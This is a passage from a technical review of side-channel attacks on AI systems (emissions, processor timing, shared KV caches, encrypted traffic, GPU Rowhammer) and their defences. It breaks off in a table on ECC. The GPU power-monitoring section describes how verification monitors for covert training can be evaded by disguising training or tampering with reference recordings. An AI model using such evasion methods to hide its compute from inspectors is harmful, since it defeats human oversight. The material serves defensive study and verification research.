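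Once the traces were ready, *BarraCUDA* took about six minutes to recover each 16-bit weight. At that rate, a model with a billion weights would take one such machine around 11,000 years. The work divides easily among many machines, so a state could perhaps manage it. But the estimate assumes that deep weights are as easy to recover as early ones, and the simulations suggest they are not. Those simulations covered image classifiers, so how errors would build up in a language model is still unknown.

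For now, a company that runs a large language model on an edge device faces a greater risk from someone copying the weights out of storage or memory than from someone measuring the device's power draw or radio emission. A small model in a microcontroller with locked memory is more exposed to these measurements, because the chip does one thing at a time and the attacker can often control the input to its sensors. If the maker has closed the debug port and protected the stored model, measuring emissions may be the easiest remaining way to get the weights.

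## How emissions reveal prompts and inputs, and how to test a device for leakage

A company that uses a freely downloadable model has no secret weights to protect, but its users' prompts are still private. In some ways, prompts are also easier to recover from a chip's emissions than weights are. The attacker needs only the most likely word, rather than the exact value of a weight, and can practise on their own device with the same model. The main difficulty is that a sentence usually passes through the chip only once, so the attacker can't average thousands of recordings of it.

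### How the hidden state becomes a word

In an October 2026 attack on Llama 3.2 1B running on a Raspberry Pi 5, Alhalawani and colleagues recorded the step in which the processor multiplies the hidden state *h* by the weight table *W*. *W* has one row for each token. To score a token, the processor multiplies each number in its row by the matching number in *h* and adds the products.

The real hidden state has 2,048 numbers, but an invented example with two numbers shows how the scores work. Suppose *h* is (1, 2) and the attacker estimates it as (2, 1).

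| Token | Row of *W* | Score from the real *h* | Score from the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| clinic | (1, 2) | 5 | 4 |
| doctor | (2, 1) | 4 | 5 |
| banana | (−1, 0) | −1 | −2 |

The model generates "clinic", while the attacker's estimate gives "doctor". Related words tend to have similar rows, so a poor estimate of *h* can still reveal the subject.

This multiplication is a good target because it is long and repetitive. *W* has about 263 million entries, and the processor uses all of them for every token. The entries never change, so the differences between recordings come largely from *h*. In the experiment, the multiplication took about 22.5 milliseconds. When the researchers hid parts of the signal from their recognition software, accuracy fell most without the middle third, where the processor was computing the products. Loading the weights at the start and converting the results at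 the end revealed much less.

### What the researchers recovered

The researchers first recorded 120,750 traces while the model generated one of 50 words related to health or privacy, such as "cancer" and "depression". They converted each trace into a spectrogram, an image of how strong each frequency is over time, and trained an image-recognition network to identify the word. Given a single test trace, the network identified the correct word 97.2% of the time, or 89.0% when trained on only 250 traces per word.

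This network can only choose from its 50 words. When the model generated a medical word that was not on the list, the network often gave a wrong answer with high confidence. An attacker could still infer from such an answer that the conversation was about health.

To recover other words, the researchers trained a second network to estimate *h* and multiplied the estimate by the public *W*. For the 50 words used in training, the correct token ranked first out of 128,256 in 94.3% of traces. They then tested a version trained to handle new words better on 25 words it had never seen. The correct token ranked in the top 100 in 67% of traces, compared with less than 0.1% for random guessing, and its median rank was 54. But it ranked in the top five in 0.0% of traces, so for a new word the attacker gets a long list of candidates. The surrounding words might help narrow the list, but the researchers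 recovered only single words, not whole answers.

The third attack aimed to recover the prompt, which also influences *h*. The researchers ran about 2.7 million prompts through the model in software and trained a second language model to reconstruct each prompt from its hidden state. They then gave this second model hidden states estimated from radio emissions. In 88.7% of 1,024 tests, the reconstruction contained the right keyword. For example, it turned a prompt asking for the words "hello pregnancy" into a differently worded request for the same phrase. In other cases, it cut off the end of "influenza" or replaced "sadness" with "sleep".

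Every prompt asked the model to repeat the keyword, and the attack recorded the chip just as it was generating that word. The prompt result therefore doesn't show that an attacker could recover a detail that never appears in the answer, such as a patient's name in a question about a drug.

### How much depends on the laboratory

The researchers assume that an attacker trains the attack on a reference device before recording signals from the victim's device. But their training and test traces came from the same collection, so the accuracy figures do not show how well the attack would work on another board. The researchers acknowledge that signals also vary between recording sessions and suggest training under a wider range of conditions.

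The researchers also fixed the processor's clock at 1.5 GHz. Processors normally change speed with the workload, which stretches or compresses the recorded signal. The test software also sent an electrical signal when the multiplication began, so the researchers knew which part of the recording to use. A real attacker would have to find that part, but this is probably the easiest problem because the model's 16 layers are clearly visible in the trace.

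The prompts are a bigger limitation. Each one made the model reply with a fixed first word, usually "hello", followed by the keyword, so the keyword was always the second token. To check whether the wording mattered, the researchers compared hidden states across 17 prompt templates. The average similarity, where 1 means identical direction, was 0.82 for the same word in different templates and 0.71 for different words in the same template. The word therefore affected the hidden states slightly more than the template did, but a long conversation would vary far more than these templates.

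The experiment shows that the device leaks words and that one recording of a word can be enough to identify it. It does not yet show that someone could follow a stranger's conversation on a device in normal use. A GPU would probably be harder to attack, as it is when the target is the model's weights. Liu, van Hoek and colleagues had already found the same basic leak. In *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel* (2025), they used a Raspberry Pi 5's emissions to tell some tokens apart and to count the tokens in an answer.

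### Recovering speech from an accelerator

Attackers can also recover a device's audio input. *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators* (Meyers, 2026) describes an attack on a speech-recognition accelerator running on an FPGA. The attacker needs no probe, but must be able to place their own circuits on the same FPGA. These circuits measure how long a signal takes to travel a short distance. When the accelerator draws more current, the supply voltage dips and the signal slows down, so the timing reveals the accelerator's power draw.

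The researchers trained a network to turn these measurements into spectrograms of one-second recordings, each containing one of 35 spoken words. When they gave the reconstructed sound to the original speech recogniser, it identified the right word in 81.0% of cases, compared with 92.2% for the original recordings and about 3% for guessing. On a larger FPGA, accuracy fell to 62.7%. When the researchers left five words out of the attacker's training data and tested all 35, accuracy averaged 74.4%, so the attack also works on words outside its training data. A fluent conversation with background noise would be much harder to reconstruct.

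In an earlier experiment in the same thesis, which recovered images of handwritten digits, the attack transferred between boards better on a small FPGA than on a larger one. On the small FPGA, the victim's classifier recognised 96.4% of the digits recovered from a second board, compared with 98.7% of the originals. On the larger one, it recognised 73.0% of the recovered digits when the researchers practised on the board they attacked, but only 55.1% when they practised on another. These results don't show whether the Raspberry Pi attack would transfer well, so it would need to be tested on a second board.

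Ordinary commercial accelerators are vulnerable too. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues reconstructed images from the radio emissions of Google's Coral Edge TPU, a low-power AI chip.

### Testing a device with TVLA

A manufacturer can check for leakage without building an attack. The usual method, test vector leakage assessment (TVLA), compares two sets of traces. In a common version, the device processes one fixed input many times for the first set and random inputs for the second. If the signal does not depend on the input, the average traces of the two sets should be almost the same at every moment.

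1. Set up the device with the hardware, software and model that will ship. A different model may leak less. Meyers shows that someone who controls the training can make a model's power draw reveal its outputs more clearly, without changing the chip.
2. Record the fixed and random inputs in a mixed order. Otherwise, the chip may warm up between the two sets and create a difference that has nothing to do with the data.
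3. Align the traces so that each point corresponds to the same moment in the computation.
4. Calculate *t* at every point, using the formula below.
5. Note where *t* is above 4.5 or below −4.5, then repeat the test with new traces. A point that crosses the same limit both times is strong evidence of leakage.

The formula is:

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

For each set, *m* is the average signal at that point, *s* is the standard deviation (how much the signal varies between traces) and *n* is the number of traces. The top of the formula is the difference between the averages, and the bottom is how much that difference would typically vary by chance.

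With large sets and no leakage, a single point has about a 7 in 1,000,000 chance of crossing the threshold. Each recording of the Raspberry Pi's multiplication contained about 11 million points. If the points were independent, about 75 would cross the threshold by chance, which is why the repeat test matters.

Suppose the averages are 10.00 and 10.02, and both standard deviations are 0.2. With 1,000 traces in each set, the denominator is √(0.04/1,000 + 0.04/1,000), or about 0.009, so *t* is about 2.2 (ignoring the minus sign) and the device passes. With 5,000 traces in each set, the denominator is 0.004, so *t* is 5 and the same device fails. *t* would reach the threshold at about 4,050 traces per set.

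A pass therefore means little without the number of traces. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) tested a defence for the Edge TPU that brought most of one layer's *t* scores below 4.5, though the peak was slightly higher. They used 20,000 traces for this test but 100,000 in their main tests. If the averages really differ, *t* grows with the square root of the number of traces, so the peak would probably be about 10 at 100,000 traces.

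The right number of traces for a test depends on what the attacker could collect. A stolen camera that processes ten images a second produces about six million traces in a week, far more than most tests use. An attacker who wants a user's prompt may get only one trace of each word, but can collect as many practice traces as they like on their own device.

When a device fails a leakage test, the result shows that it leaks information but not that an attack would work. The weight change that Horvath and colleagues detected on a large GPU is an example. A failed attack also doesn't prove that a device is safe, because another way of analyzing the same signals may succeed. On the Raspberry Pi, networks given the raw traces identified the 50 words with only 5% to 7% accuracy, compared with 2% for guessing. Accuracy was 97.2% when the same signals were converted to spectrograms.

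Comparing fixed and random inputs mainly shows whether inputs leak. To test whether weights leak, an evaluator should keep the inputs the same and change the weights. Because the formula compares only averages, it can miss secrets that affect only the spread of the signal or that appear only when an attacker combines measurements from several points in time.

### Comparing the countermeasures

Countermeasures either break the link between the signal and the secret or make the signal harder to measure. The formula also helps estimate how effective they are. If added noise doubles the standard deviation, an attacker needs about four times as many traces to reach the same *t*. If a shield cuts the signal to a tenth without reducing the noise, the attacker needs about a hundred times as many.

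| Countermeasure | How it works | Overhead | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Splits each value into random shares and computes on them separately | At least twice the multiplications with two shares, plus special circuits or software for other steps | Untested against the Raspberry Pi attack |
| Shuffling | Changes the order of operations at random | Random numbers and extra bookkeeping; hard to add to a finished parallel chip | Untested against the Raspberry Pi attack |
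| Added noise, here by switching between versions of the weights | Makes the signal vary even when the input stays the same | 3.2 times the inference time for a partly protected image classifier | Peak *t* fell by 71% and 49% in the two protected layers |
| Shielding | Weakens radio emissions with a metal enclosure | Cost, weight and possibly heat | Untested against the Raspberry Pi attack |
| Keeping people away from the board | Prevents close or long measurements | Locks, tamper detection and slower repairs | No controlled test, but reading weights from a metre away was unreliable |

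Masking has the strongest theory behind it. To hide the number 7, a chip could pick a random number such as 52 and work with two shares, 52 and −45, which add up to 7. Neither share alone reveals the original. Multiplying by a known weight is easy, because the chip can multiply each share separately and then add the results. Activation functions are harder. ReLU's output, for instance, depends on whether the total is positive, and adding the shares to find out would expose the total. Kurian and colleagues note that masking a neural network efficiently requires custom circuits, so a company can't add it to chips it already owns.

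Shuffling suits processors that do one thing at a time. If an operation can happen at any of 16 moments, an attacker who looks at one moment sees the right operation only one time in 16. The correlation falls to about a sixteenth, so the attack needs up to 256 times as many traces. An attacker can reduce that number by adding up the signal from all 16 moments. On a GPU or Edge TPU, many operations run in parallel, and the device maker often can't change their order.

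Kurian and colleagues therefore put the randomness into the model. They train several versions of each protected layer, with different weights but similar accuracy, and select one at random for every inference. The Edge TPU can't choose between instructions while it runs, so it computes all the versions and multiplies the unwanted results by zero. With three versions of the first two layers of an image classifier, inference time rose from 19.5 to 62.0 milliseconds. The model file grew by 4%, and accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points.

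The reductions in *t* mean that an attacker would need roughly 12 times as many traces to see the same leakage in the first layer and four times as many in the second. That helps against an attacker who has the device for an hour, but much less if they have it for a week. The method also protects only weights, so it would do little for a hospital worried about its patients' scans. In a small digit classifier, the peak score for the second layer fell from 312 to 101, but the score for the first layer, which handles the input directly, barely changed, from 155 to 152.

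Alhalawani and colleagues propose shielding, shuffling and masking to protect prompts, but they tested none of them. Until someone does, the most sensible first step for a finished product is to keep people away from the board with a locked enclosure, tamper detection and no exposed power connections. A shield can also help, but not against someone who measures the current in the power cable. Neither measure protects against another customer's circuits on a shared FPGA, so an owner with private inputs should not share the chip.

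### Using power draw to monitor a device

Defenders can measure the same signals to check what a chip is doing. This is useful when they don't trust the software on the machine, because an operator can falsify readings from the chip's own sensors more easily than those from a separate probe on the power cable. Researchers are mainly interested in using these measurements to verify international agreements on AI, under which an inspector might need to confirm that a data centre is not secretly training a model.

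In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 GPU running 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen. Training stood out because the GPU briefly draws less power when it updates the weights. When the researchers disguised training by mixing small LoRA updates with ordinary inference, detection fell to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the brief drop in power raised detection of the disguised training to at least 98%.

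A classifier like this needs examples of forbidden work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) describes a method that needs only recordings of the work the operator has declared. It learns what the current looks like during that work and flags anything sufficiently different. Kimpson tested it on one H200 with a small language model of 168 million weights. The method flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows containing training, including training disguised in five ways. When run as a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 training sessions hidden among periods of inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

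The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for most of that time and generated text for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no false alarms during text generation, but that period was so short that the true rate could still be as high as about six an hour. The test also left out the LoRA disguise that had caused Gargiulo and Kulp the most trouble.

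The method's main weakness is that an operator can tamper with the reference recordings. The monitor sets its alarm threshold from about 28 minutes of declared work. Adding 90 seconds of training to those recordings raised the threshold enough to hide one form of training completely, without causing extra alarms that might have revealed the tampering. Testing the monitor with undisguised training would not have revealed the tampering either, because the monitor still detected that training. An inspector therefore has to supervise the reference recordings and also test the monitor with disguised training. An alarm shows only that the GPU did something undeclared, which could be harmless.

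Identifying the type of work is also easier than measuring the amount. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power draw alone puts only a weak limit on how much computation could be hidden, because the energy used per operation varies so much.

A camera or motor controller might be easier to monitor than a data-centre GPU because it runs the same few programs all the time. Meyers used voltage sensors inside an FPGA to detect both hardware faults and inputs unlike the training data while the accelerator was running. Such monitoring could catch a fault between the periodic checks with stored test images. However, the speech attack used the same kind of sensor, so the device has to protect the sensor readings as carefully as the original input.

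## Timing leaks on processors and in shared language-model services

An attacker needs only a clock to measure timing, whereas measuring a chip's emissions requires a probe, or at least a circuit close to the victim's. The attacker can therefore often measure timing from another program on the same machine, from another customer's account or from somewhere along the network.

Most timing leaks in AI systems occur because engineers reduce computation by letting models skip work that a particular input doesn't need. Anyone who can time the computation can then tell how much was skipped. Making every input take the same time would prevent these leaks, but every input would then take as long as the slowest one. For example, some language models pass each token through only 2 of 16 specialised parts, called experts. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Dizani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running all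 16 to hide the choice could take up to eight times as long.

### Shortcuts inside the processor

| Shortcut | What it saves | What the time can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping zeros | Multiplications whose result is always zero | How many of the weights or inputs are zero |
| Early exit | The remaining layers, once the model is confident | How confident the model was |
| Expert routing | All experts except the few chosen for this token | Which experts ran, and so something about the token |
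| Processor cache | Slow reads from main memory | Which data another program used recently |
| Power gating | Electricity for idle circuits | Whether another program used a circuit recently |

Cache timing is the oldest of these methods. Kalyanapu and colleagues cite Cache Telepathy, an attack that used cache timing to recover a neural network's architecture. The newer attacks target AMX, a unit for multiplying matrices that Intel builds into the cores of its recent Xeon server processors.

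Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found in *THOR* that AMX works faster on zeros. On a Xeon Gold 5420+, a program with 1,000 multiplications averaged 54,005 clock cycles when the data contained no zeros, 45,953 when it was half zeros and 38,747 when it was all zeros. An attacker can use this to find the zeros among a model's weights, because a non-zero input takes slightly longer than a zero input only when the matching weight is not zero.

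The attacker needs an ordinary program on the same server, without administrator rights, and permission to send inputs to the model. The researchers correctly classified 60% of 64 hidden weights as zero or non-zero after 5 minutes of timing the model's responses, and all of them after 50 minutes. Running the model in one of Intel's protected SGX areas would not help, because the timing difference is the same there.

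THOR is still far from being able to steal a model. The test network had a single layer, and the attack does not reveal the values of the non-zero weights. At the same rate, mapping the zeros in a model with a billion weights would take about 1,500 years. A map of zeros could help someone design misleading inputs, but the researchers did not test this.

### GateBleed and the sleeping matrix unit

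The same group at North Carolina State University also found that AMX powers down in stages when idle. A multiplication takes about 50 cycles when the unit is fully on and up to 20,000 (about 10 microseconds) when it has been idle for long enough. In GateBleed, the attacker runs a small program on the same core as the model and times the program's own multiplication. If the multiplication is slow, the model has not used the unit recently.

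GateBleed can reveal whether a text was in a model's training data, which is known as membership inference. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. A model with an early exit therefore stops sooner on those examples, and the matrix unit has longer to switch off. Some developers hide early exits by adding dummy instructions so that every answer takes the same time. GateBleed still works against this defence if the dummy instructions don't use the matrix unit.

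On a Xeon Gold 5420+, the attack correctly identified whether a text was in the training data 81% of the time for a 24-layer language model with an exit after the twelfth layer. It recognised 78% of the training examples and wrongly flagged 16% of the other texts. But the model was trained on only 784 English sentences, so it probably memorised much of them. At these rates, if only one candidate text in 100 were in the training data, about 95% of the texts the attack flagged would be false alarms.

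The attack was more accurate at detecting whether the model had exited early, and was correct in 99.72% of trials on a small classifier of handwritten digits. It also identified which of two experts a model had used, with 100% accuracy when one expert had at least eight more layers than the other. Accuracy fell to 69% when the difference was three layers, and was no better than guessing when it was two. Experts of equal size would presumably leak much less in this way.

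Intel confirmed the findings, and Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024. According to the slides *GateBleed*, by Kalyanapu, Dizani and colleagues, the update removes only the two slowest stages, so the attacks on AI models still work. Keeping the unit switched on prevents the attacks but uses up to 12% more power. Keeping it in its slowest state uses no extra power but makes programs up to 35% slower. The researchers prefer to switch the unit off whenever the processor changes from one program to another, which uses 2% to 12% more power depending on how often that happens. Cloud customers can't make this change, but they can rent whole cores or a whole machine so that other customers' programs don't run beside the model.

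### How a shared prompt cache reveals what someone else sent

Hosted language models have a larger timing leak, which an attacker can exploit without running a program on the server. Before it answers, a language model computes intermediate results for every token in the prompt and stores them in the KV cache. These results depend only on the token and the text before it, so if two prompts begin with the same text, the server can compute the results for that part once and reuse them. This saves a lot of computation, because many prompts start with the same long instructions or document. But if the server shares its cache among customers, one customer can infer from a fast answer that somebody else has recently sent the same text.

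Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured how caching a prompt's prefix affects response time on an Nvidia A100 running a model with seven billion weights. With a shared prefix of 2,119 tokens, the first token of the answer arrived after 149.6 milliseconds when the prefix was new and after 32.8 milliseconds when it was cached.

Suppose a law firm asks a hosted model about a confidential contract, and an attacker has several drafts, one of which might be that contract. The times in this example are invented but close to Addagada's measurements.

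| Text the attacker sends | Time to first token | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 151 ms | New to the server |
| Draft A | 148 ms | New to the server |
| Draft B | 34 ms | Somebody sent it recently |
| Draft C | 92 ms | Somebody sent a text with the same first half |

The attacker learns that another customer is working on draft B, but not which customer. Draft C gets a partial speedup because it begins with the same text as draft B. The attacker gets only one useful measurement per draft, because their own request caches the text and makes the next attempt fast too.

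Recovering a text the attacker doesn't have is much harder. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, stores results in blocks of 16 tokens, so the attacker would have to guess a whole block at once, from about 10⁸³ combinations. Addagada points out that requests that follow a standard template are an exception. In "Show transactions for account 12345678 in May", the attacker may know everything except the account number, which leaves at most 100 million possibilities. Checking one known account number takes a single guess. InputSnatch, an earlier attack that Addagada cites, recovered the disease in 62% of attempts on structured medical prompts, but symptom descriptions in only 13.5%.

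Other traffic on a server makes cache timing measurements less reliable. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, compared pairs of cached and uncached requests on a server that real users were also using. The cached request was faster in 79% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This fell to 63% when two additional programs kept the server busy. Adding more programs made no clear difference. Abu Bakar does not treat a busy server as a defence, because an attacker can repeat the measurement with different texts or wait for a quiet moment.

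### Separating users, sharing selectively or adding delay

| Defence | How it works | Main cost | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-user separation | Each user can reuse only their own cached text | The server recomputes text that many users send | Nothing between separated users through cache hits |
| Selective sharing | Users share only text that seems harmless | Sensitive text loses the benefit of reuse | Sensitive text that the filter misses, and who is using which shared text |
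| Added delay | The server reuses text but holds back the answer | Slower answers | The time saved for other requests |

To separate users, the server usually adds a secret value, called a salt, to each stored block's label. The same text then has a different label for each user, so one user's request never finds another's blocks. Losing this sharing can noticeably slow responses. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that isolating users raised the typical wait for the first token by about 45% for a 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load. For smaller models, the wait rose several-fold as the load increased.

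Addagada proposes a version with less overhead that adds the salt only where the private part of the prompt begins, so users still share the standard instructions before it. He did not build this version, but he estimates that with 2,000 tokens of shared instructions and 119 private ones, the server would keep about 93% of the benefit. With 1,500 shared tokens, it would keep about 63%.

Selective sharing depends on a filter that recognises sensitive text. SafeKV, for instance, keeps new text private until its filter clears it, and its developers report that it stops more than 94% of attacks on average. But even harmless text can reveal something private, because a person's question determines which public document an assistant looks up. If a patient asks about a rare disease, the server may load a public leaflet about it, and a fast response would then reveal that somebody had asked.

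Yan and Zhang's system keeps all text in the shared cache and looks for signs of an attack. Recovering an unknown text takes many guesses about what follows the same opening words, and ordinary users rarely make so many. Once the guesses exceed a limit, the system delays its answers to requests with that opening so that they take as long as answers to requests for new text. The GPU still reuses the cached results, so the server handled up to 1.6 times as many requests as with isolation. The system reduced the success of three published attacks almost to chance.

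### Where the saved time goes

*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, November 2026) showed that delaying the answer to the request that found cached text is not enough to prevent a timing leak. A server processes requests in steps, with a limit on how many tokens fit into each, so when it can skip part of one request, every request waiting behind it moves forward. On an idle server, reusing 1,024 tokens made each of the 16 requests in the queue finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

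An attacker can therefore ignore the answer to the request that tests the secret text. Instead, they send a group of short requests around it and observe when those finish. The short requests contain unrelated text, so a defence that delays only suspicious requests does not delay them.

The researchers tested this while replaying recorded traffic from a real service at up to half of the server's capacity. For secret texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, the attacker answered "cached" in 732 of 733 trials when the text was in the cache, and in 1 of 782 when it was not. Under that load, the attacker could learn almost nothing about a 1,024-token text from the test request's own response time, which fits Abu Bakar's results. A defender who measured only that response time could wrongly conclude that the traffic had hidden the leak.

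Sun and Xiao tested an ideal version of Yan and Zhang's idea, not their actual system. In the ideal version, the suspicious request looks exactly like one for new text, but a single attempt was still enough for the attack to work on two widely used serving programs. Yan and Zhang's system also lets the first few guesses through, so it would probably not stop someone who only wants to check one text.

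Adding random delays to every answer defends against the attack only if the delays are very long. To make the attack nearly useless on an idle server, the average delay had to be 9 to 16 times the time saved, or between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per answer. Random noise of about 20 milliseconds, which Addagada had found sufficient in a simulation, barely weakened the attack for longer texts.

The paper also proves a general limit. Let ε be the attacker's advantage, meaning the chance of answering "cached" when the text is there minus the chance of answering "cached" when it is not. Suppose a defence keeps this below ε for every text, and *k* other customers have sent a particular text. Then the average benefit that a customer gets from their having sent it is at most

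*R* × *k* × ε

where *R* is the range of possible benefit. If waiting times can differ by at most 1,000 milliseconds, three other customers have sent the text and ε is 0.01, the average saving can't exceed 30 milliseconds. If ε is zero, the customer saves nothing. The reason is fairly simple: an attacker is also a customer, so any improvement that customers can notice is also a signal the attacker can read.

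In principle, the provider can keep the saving for itself by releasing each answer when it would have been ready without sharing. The idle GPU time could then reduce the electricity bill. But the provider can only estimate how long the skipped work would have taken, so it has to add a safety margin to every step that might contain shared text. In one illustration, these margins used up the saving from a 1,024-token match within 0.4 to 50 seconds.

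The proof covers customers who stay within normal sending limits but does not cover models that use expert routing. The researchers did not attack a commercial service. Their method checks whether a known text is in the cache and does not reconstruct unknown text. It is better for confirming a suspicion than for searching widely. They estimate that a positive answer is right at least 62% of the time if one candidate in 100 is in the cache, but at least 14% of the time if only one in 1,000 is.

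Sun and Xiao recommend separating caches between groups that don't trust each other, which seems the safest choice for private prompts. Commercial providers already limit sharing to an organisation, workspace or account. That doesn't protect the customers of a reseller that sends everyone's prompts through one account, or two hospital departments that must keep records from each other. The reseller or hospital knows which groups need separate caches, so it has to tell the provider. Separate caches also don't remove data that earlier jobs leave in GPU memory.

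### Topics in encrypted traffic

A network observer can see a chatbot's encrypted answer in transit without having an account on the server or sending any requests. Chatbots usually send each word or group of words as soon as it is ready. Encryption adds only a constant amount to the length, so packet sizes follow the lengths of the words. The gaps between packets also vary with how the model generates the answer.

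In Whisper Leak, the attack mentioned in the first section, Microsoft researchers tried to recognise questions about one topic, the legality of money laundering. They used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about it, and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions and trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timing. The final test used 20 versions that the classifiers had not seen.

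The result depends heavily on how rare the topic is. Suppose an internet provider watches 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering, and its classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the unrelated ones:

10,000 × 0.001 = 10 false alarms for each real case

Even if the classifier caught every real case, only one alarm in 11 would be right. If it caught 20% of real cases, there would be 50 false alarms for each real case it found.

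Microsoft estimates that at this ratio, an observer could identify 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms for 17 of the 28 models, and half of the target conversations for eight of those models. Other models were much harder to read. For Amazon's two Nova models, about 0.1% of alarms would be correct.

Microsoft recorded far too few conversations to test its estimate of no false alarms. For several models, catching 50% of the target conversations instead of 20% reduced the share of correct alarms from 100% to 10.5%. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated test conversations would cause a drop of that size. If the test sets were that small, a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have about a 10% chance of raising no false alarms. Microsoft also calls these figures projections. Still, an observer could make mistakes less likely by watching the same person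 over many conversations.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used 60,000 conversations on ten open models to test whether encrypted traffic reveals what kind of request a user has made. From the traffic alone, their classifier identified which of six kinds a request was, such as writing code or summarising a text, with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. The observer knew that every request belonged to one of the six kinds, and each kind had only ten different prompts, so the result is weak evidence about real conversations, which are more varied.

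Some techniques for speeding up answers add to the leak. In speculative decoding, a quick method proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. The main model accepts more tokens at a time when the text is predictable, which changes the pattern of packets. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026) quotes a study that used such patterns to identify prompts. Depending on the method, accuracy ranged from 24% to 99.6% even when the model's answers varied a lot, compared with 2% for guessing.

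### How well padding works

Microsoft began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to make changes, and several did not reply. All the main results predate these fixes, and most of the models involved have since been replaced.

OpenAI's protection adds a field of random text of random length to each piece of the answer. The user's software ignores the field, but an observer can no longer calculate the length of each word. Microsoft and Mistral use a similar method. In Microsoft's test on GPT-4o mini, padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. The score combines the share of target conversations the classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

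That seemingly small improvement matters more when the topic is rare. Four of the unprotected models had scores between 90% and 94%. With 10,000 other conversations for every target conversation, an observer who wanted to catch 10% of the targets on these models would be right in at most 2.3% of alarms. This supports Microsoft's assessment that its padding makes the attack no longer a practical risk. However, padding does not hide the timing, and the classifiers improved as Microsoft gave them more data.

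Sending several tokens together also helps, though groups of five lowered the score for GPT-4o mini by only 3.5 percentage points. Adding fake packets lowered it by 4.8 points and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Sending packets of equal size at a constant rate would hide much more, but it would use more data and slow down answers.

Evidence also suggests that padding is not enough for specialised services. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied medical and legal applications built on models such as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. They recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation, despite padding and other protections. Pouryousef and colleagues explain that the attack first collects examples from the application and then matches the observed traffic to likely text. This is probably easier when an application answers a narrow range of questions,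 so the figure may not apply to a general chatbot. But a hospital should not rely on its provider's random padding alone. It could turn off word-by-word display, so that an observer sees roughly how long the answer is but not the length of each word.

### What disappears on a local device

| Leak | Model running alone on a local device | When the leak returns |
|---|---|---|
| Packet sizes and timing | Gone, because the answer does not cross a network | The device streams its answers to another device |
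| Shared KV cache | Gone, because there is no other user | Several people or apps share one local model |
| Processor timing | Gone, if nobody else can run programs or time the answers | An untrusted app runs on the same chip, or an outsider can send inputs |

A language model running on a phone usually shares the processor with other apps. Sun and Xiao cite work from 2025 by Gao and colleagues on leaks through the processor's cache during local language-model inference. A language model looks up a row in a table for each token it reads, so an app that can tell which rows are in the cache may learn some of the words. THOR and GateBleed don't apply to phones, because phones don't have Intel's matrix unit. Kalyanapu and colleagues suggest that other accelerators that switch off idle circuits could have similar delays, but they tested only Intel's.

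Running locally also does nothing about someone who can record the device's radio emissions, as in the attack on the Raspberry Pi.

An embedded controller often runs one fixed program, which rules out most of these attacks. A controller that accepts outside inputs and replies as soon as it finishes is still exposed, because the sender can time the reply. If the model has an early exit, the reply time reveals the model's confidence. The simplest remedy is to send every result at a fixed time, late enough for the slowest input. Many motor and vehicle controllers already work to a fixed schedule, so the extra delay may affect them very little.

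## Bit flips and leftover data in accelerator memory

A program that shares an accelerator with a model can sometimes flip bits in the model's weights by reading its own memory very rapidly. On some GPUs, it could also read data that the model had left in memory.

### How reading one row changes its neighbours

DRAM stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. To read any part of a row, the chip activates it by copying the whole row into a buffer. Each activation makes cells in nearby rows leak a little charge. Cells also leak on their own, so the memory controller refreshes every row regularly, at most 32 milliseconds apart for GDDR6, the memory on many graphics cards. A Rowhammer attack activates a row so often between two refreshes that a cell in a nearby row loses enough charge to change its bit.

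Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits by repeatedly activating a memory row on a separate graphics card, in *GPUHammer*. On the RTX A6000, an Nvidia workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, a flip took at least 12,300 activations of one row, and the GPU could perform close to 500,000 in a refresh period. In earlier tests they cite, the threshold was 139,000 for DDR3 memory, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, which many phones use, so newer memory has generally been easier to flip.

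Memory makers responded with target row refresh, in which the chip detects rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. But the chip can track only a few rows at a time, so attackers also activate many decoy rows to keep it from tracking the ones that cause the bit flips.

### What ECC repairs and what it gets wrong

ECC is the next defence. It stores extra check bits with the data, and on these GPUs it can repair one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. Three flips can make it return the wrong value. Suppose the memory stores 0 as 0000 and 1 as 1111, and treats everything else as an error. If three flips turn 0000 into 0111, ECC treats it as 1111 with one flipped bit and "repairs" it to 1111, so the memory returns 1 instead of 0.

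| Bits flipped | 0000 becomes | What ECC does |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0001 | Restores 0000, the nearest valid value |
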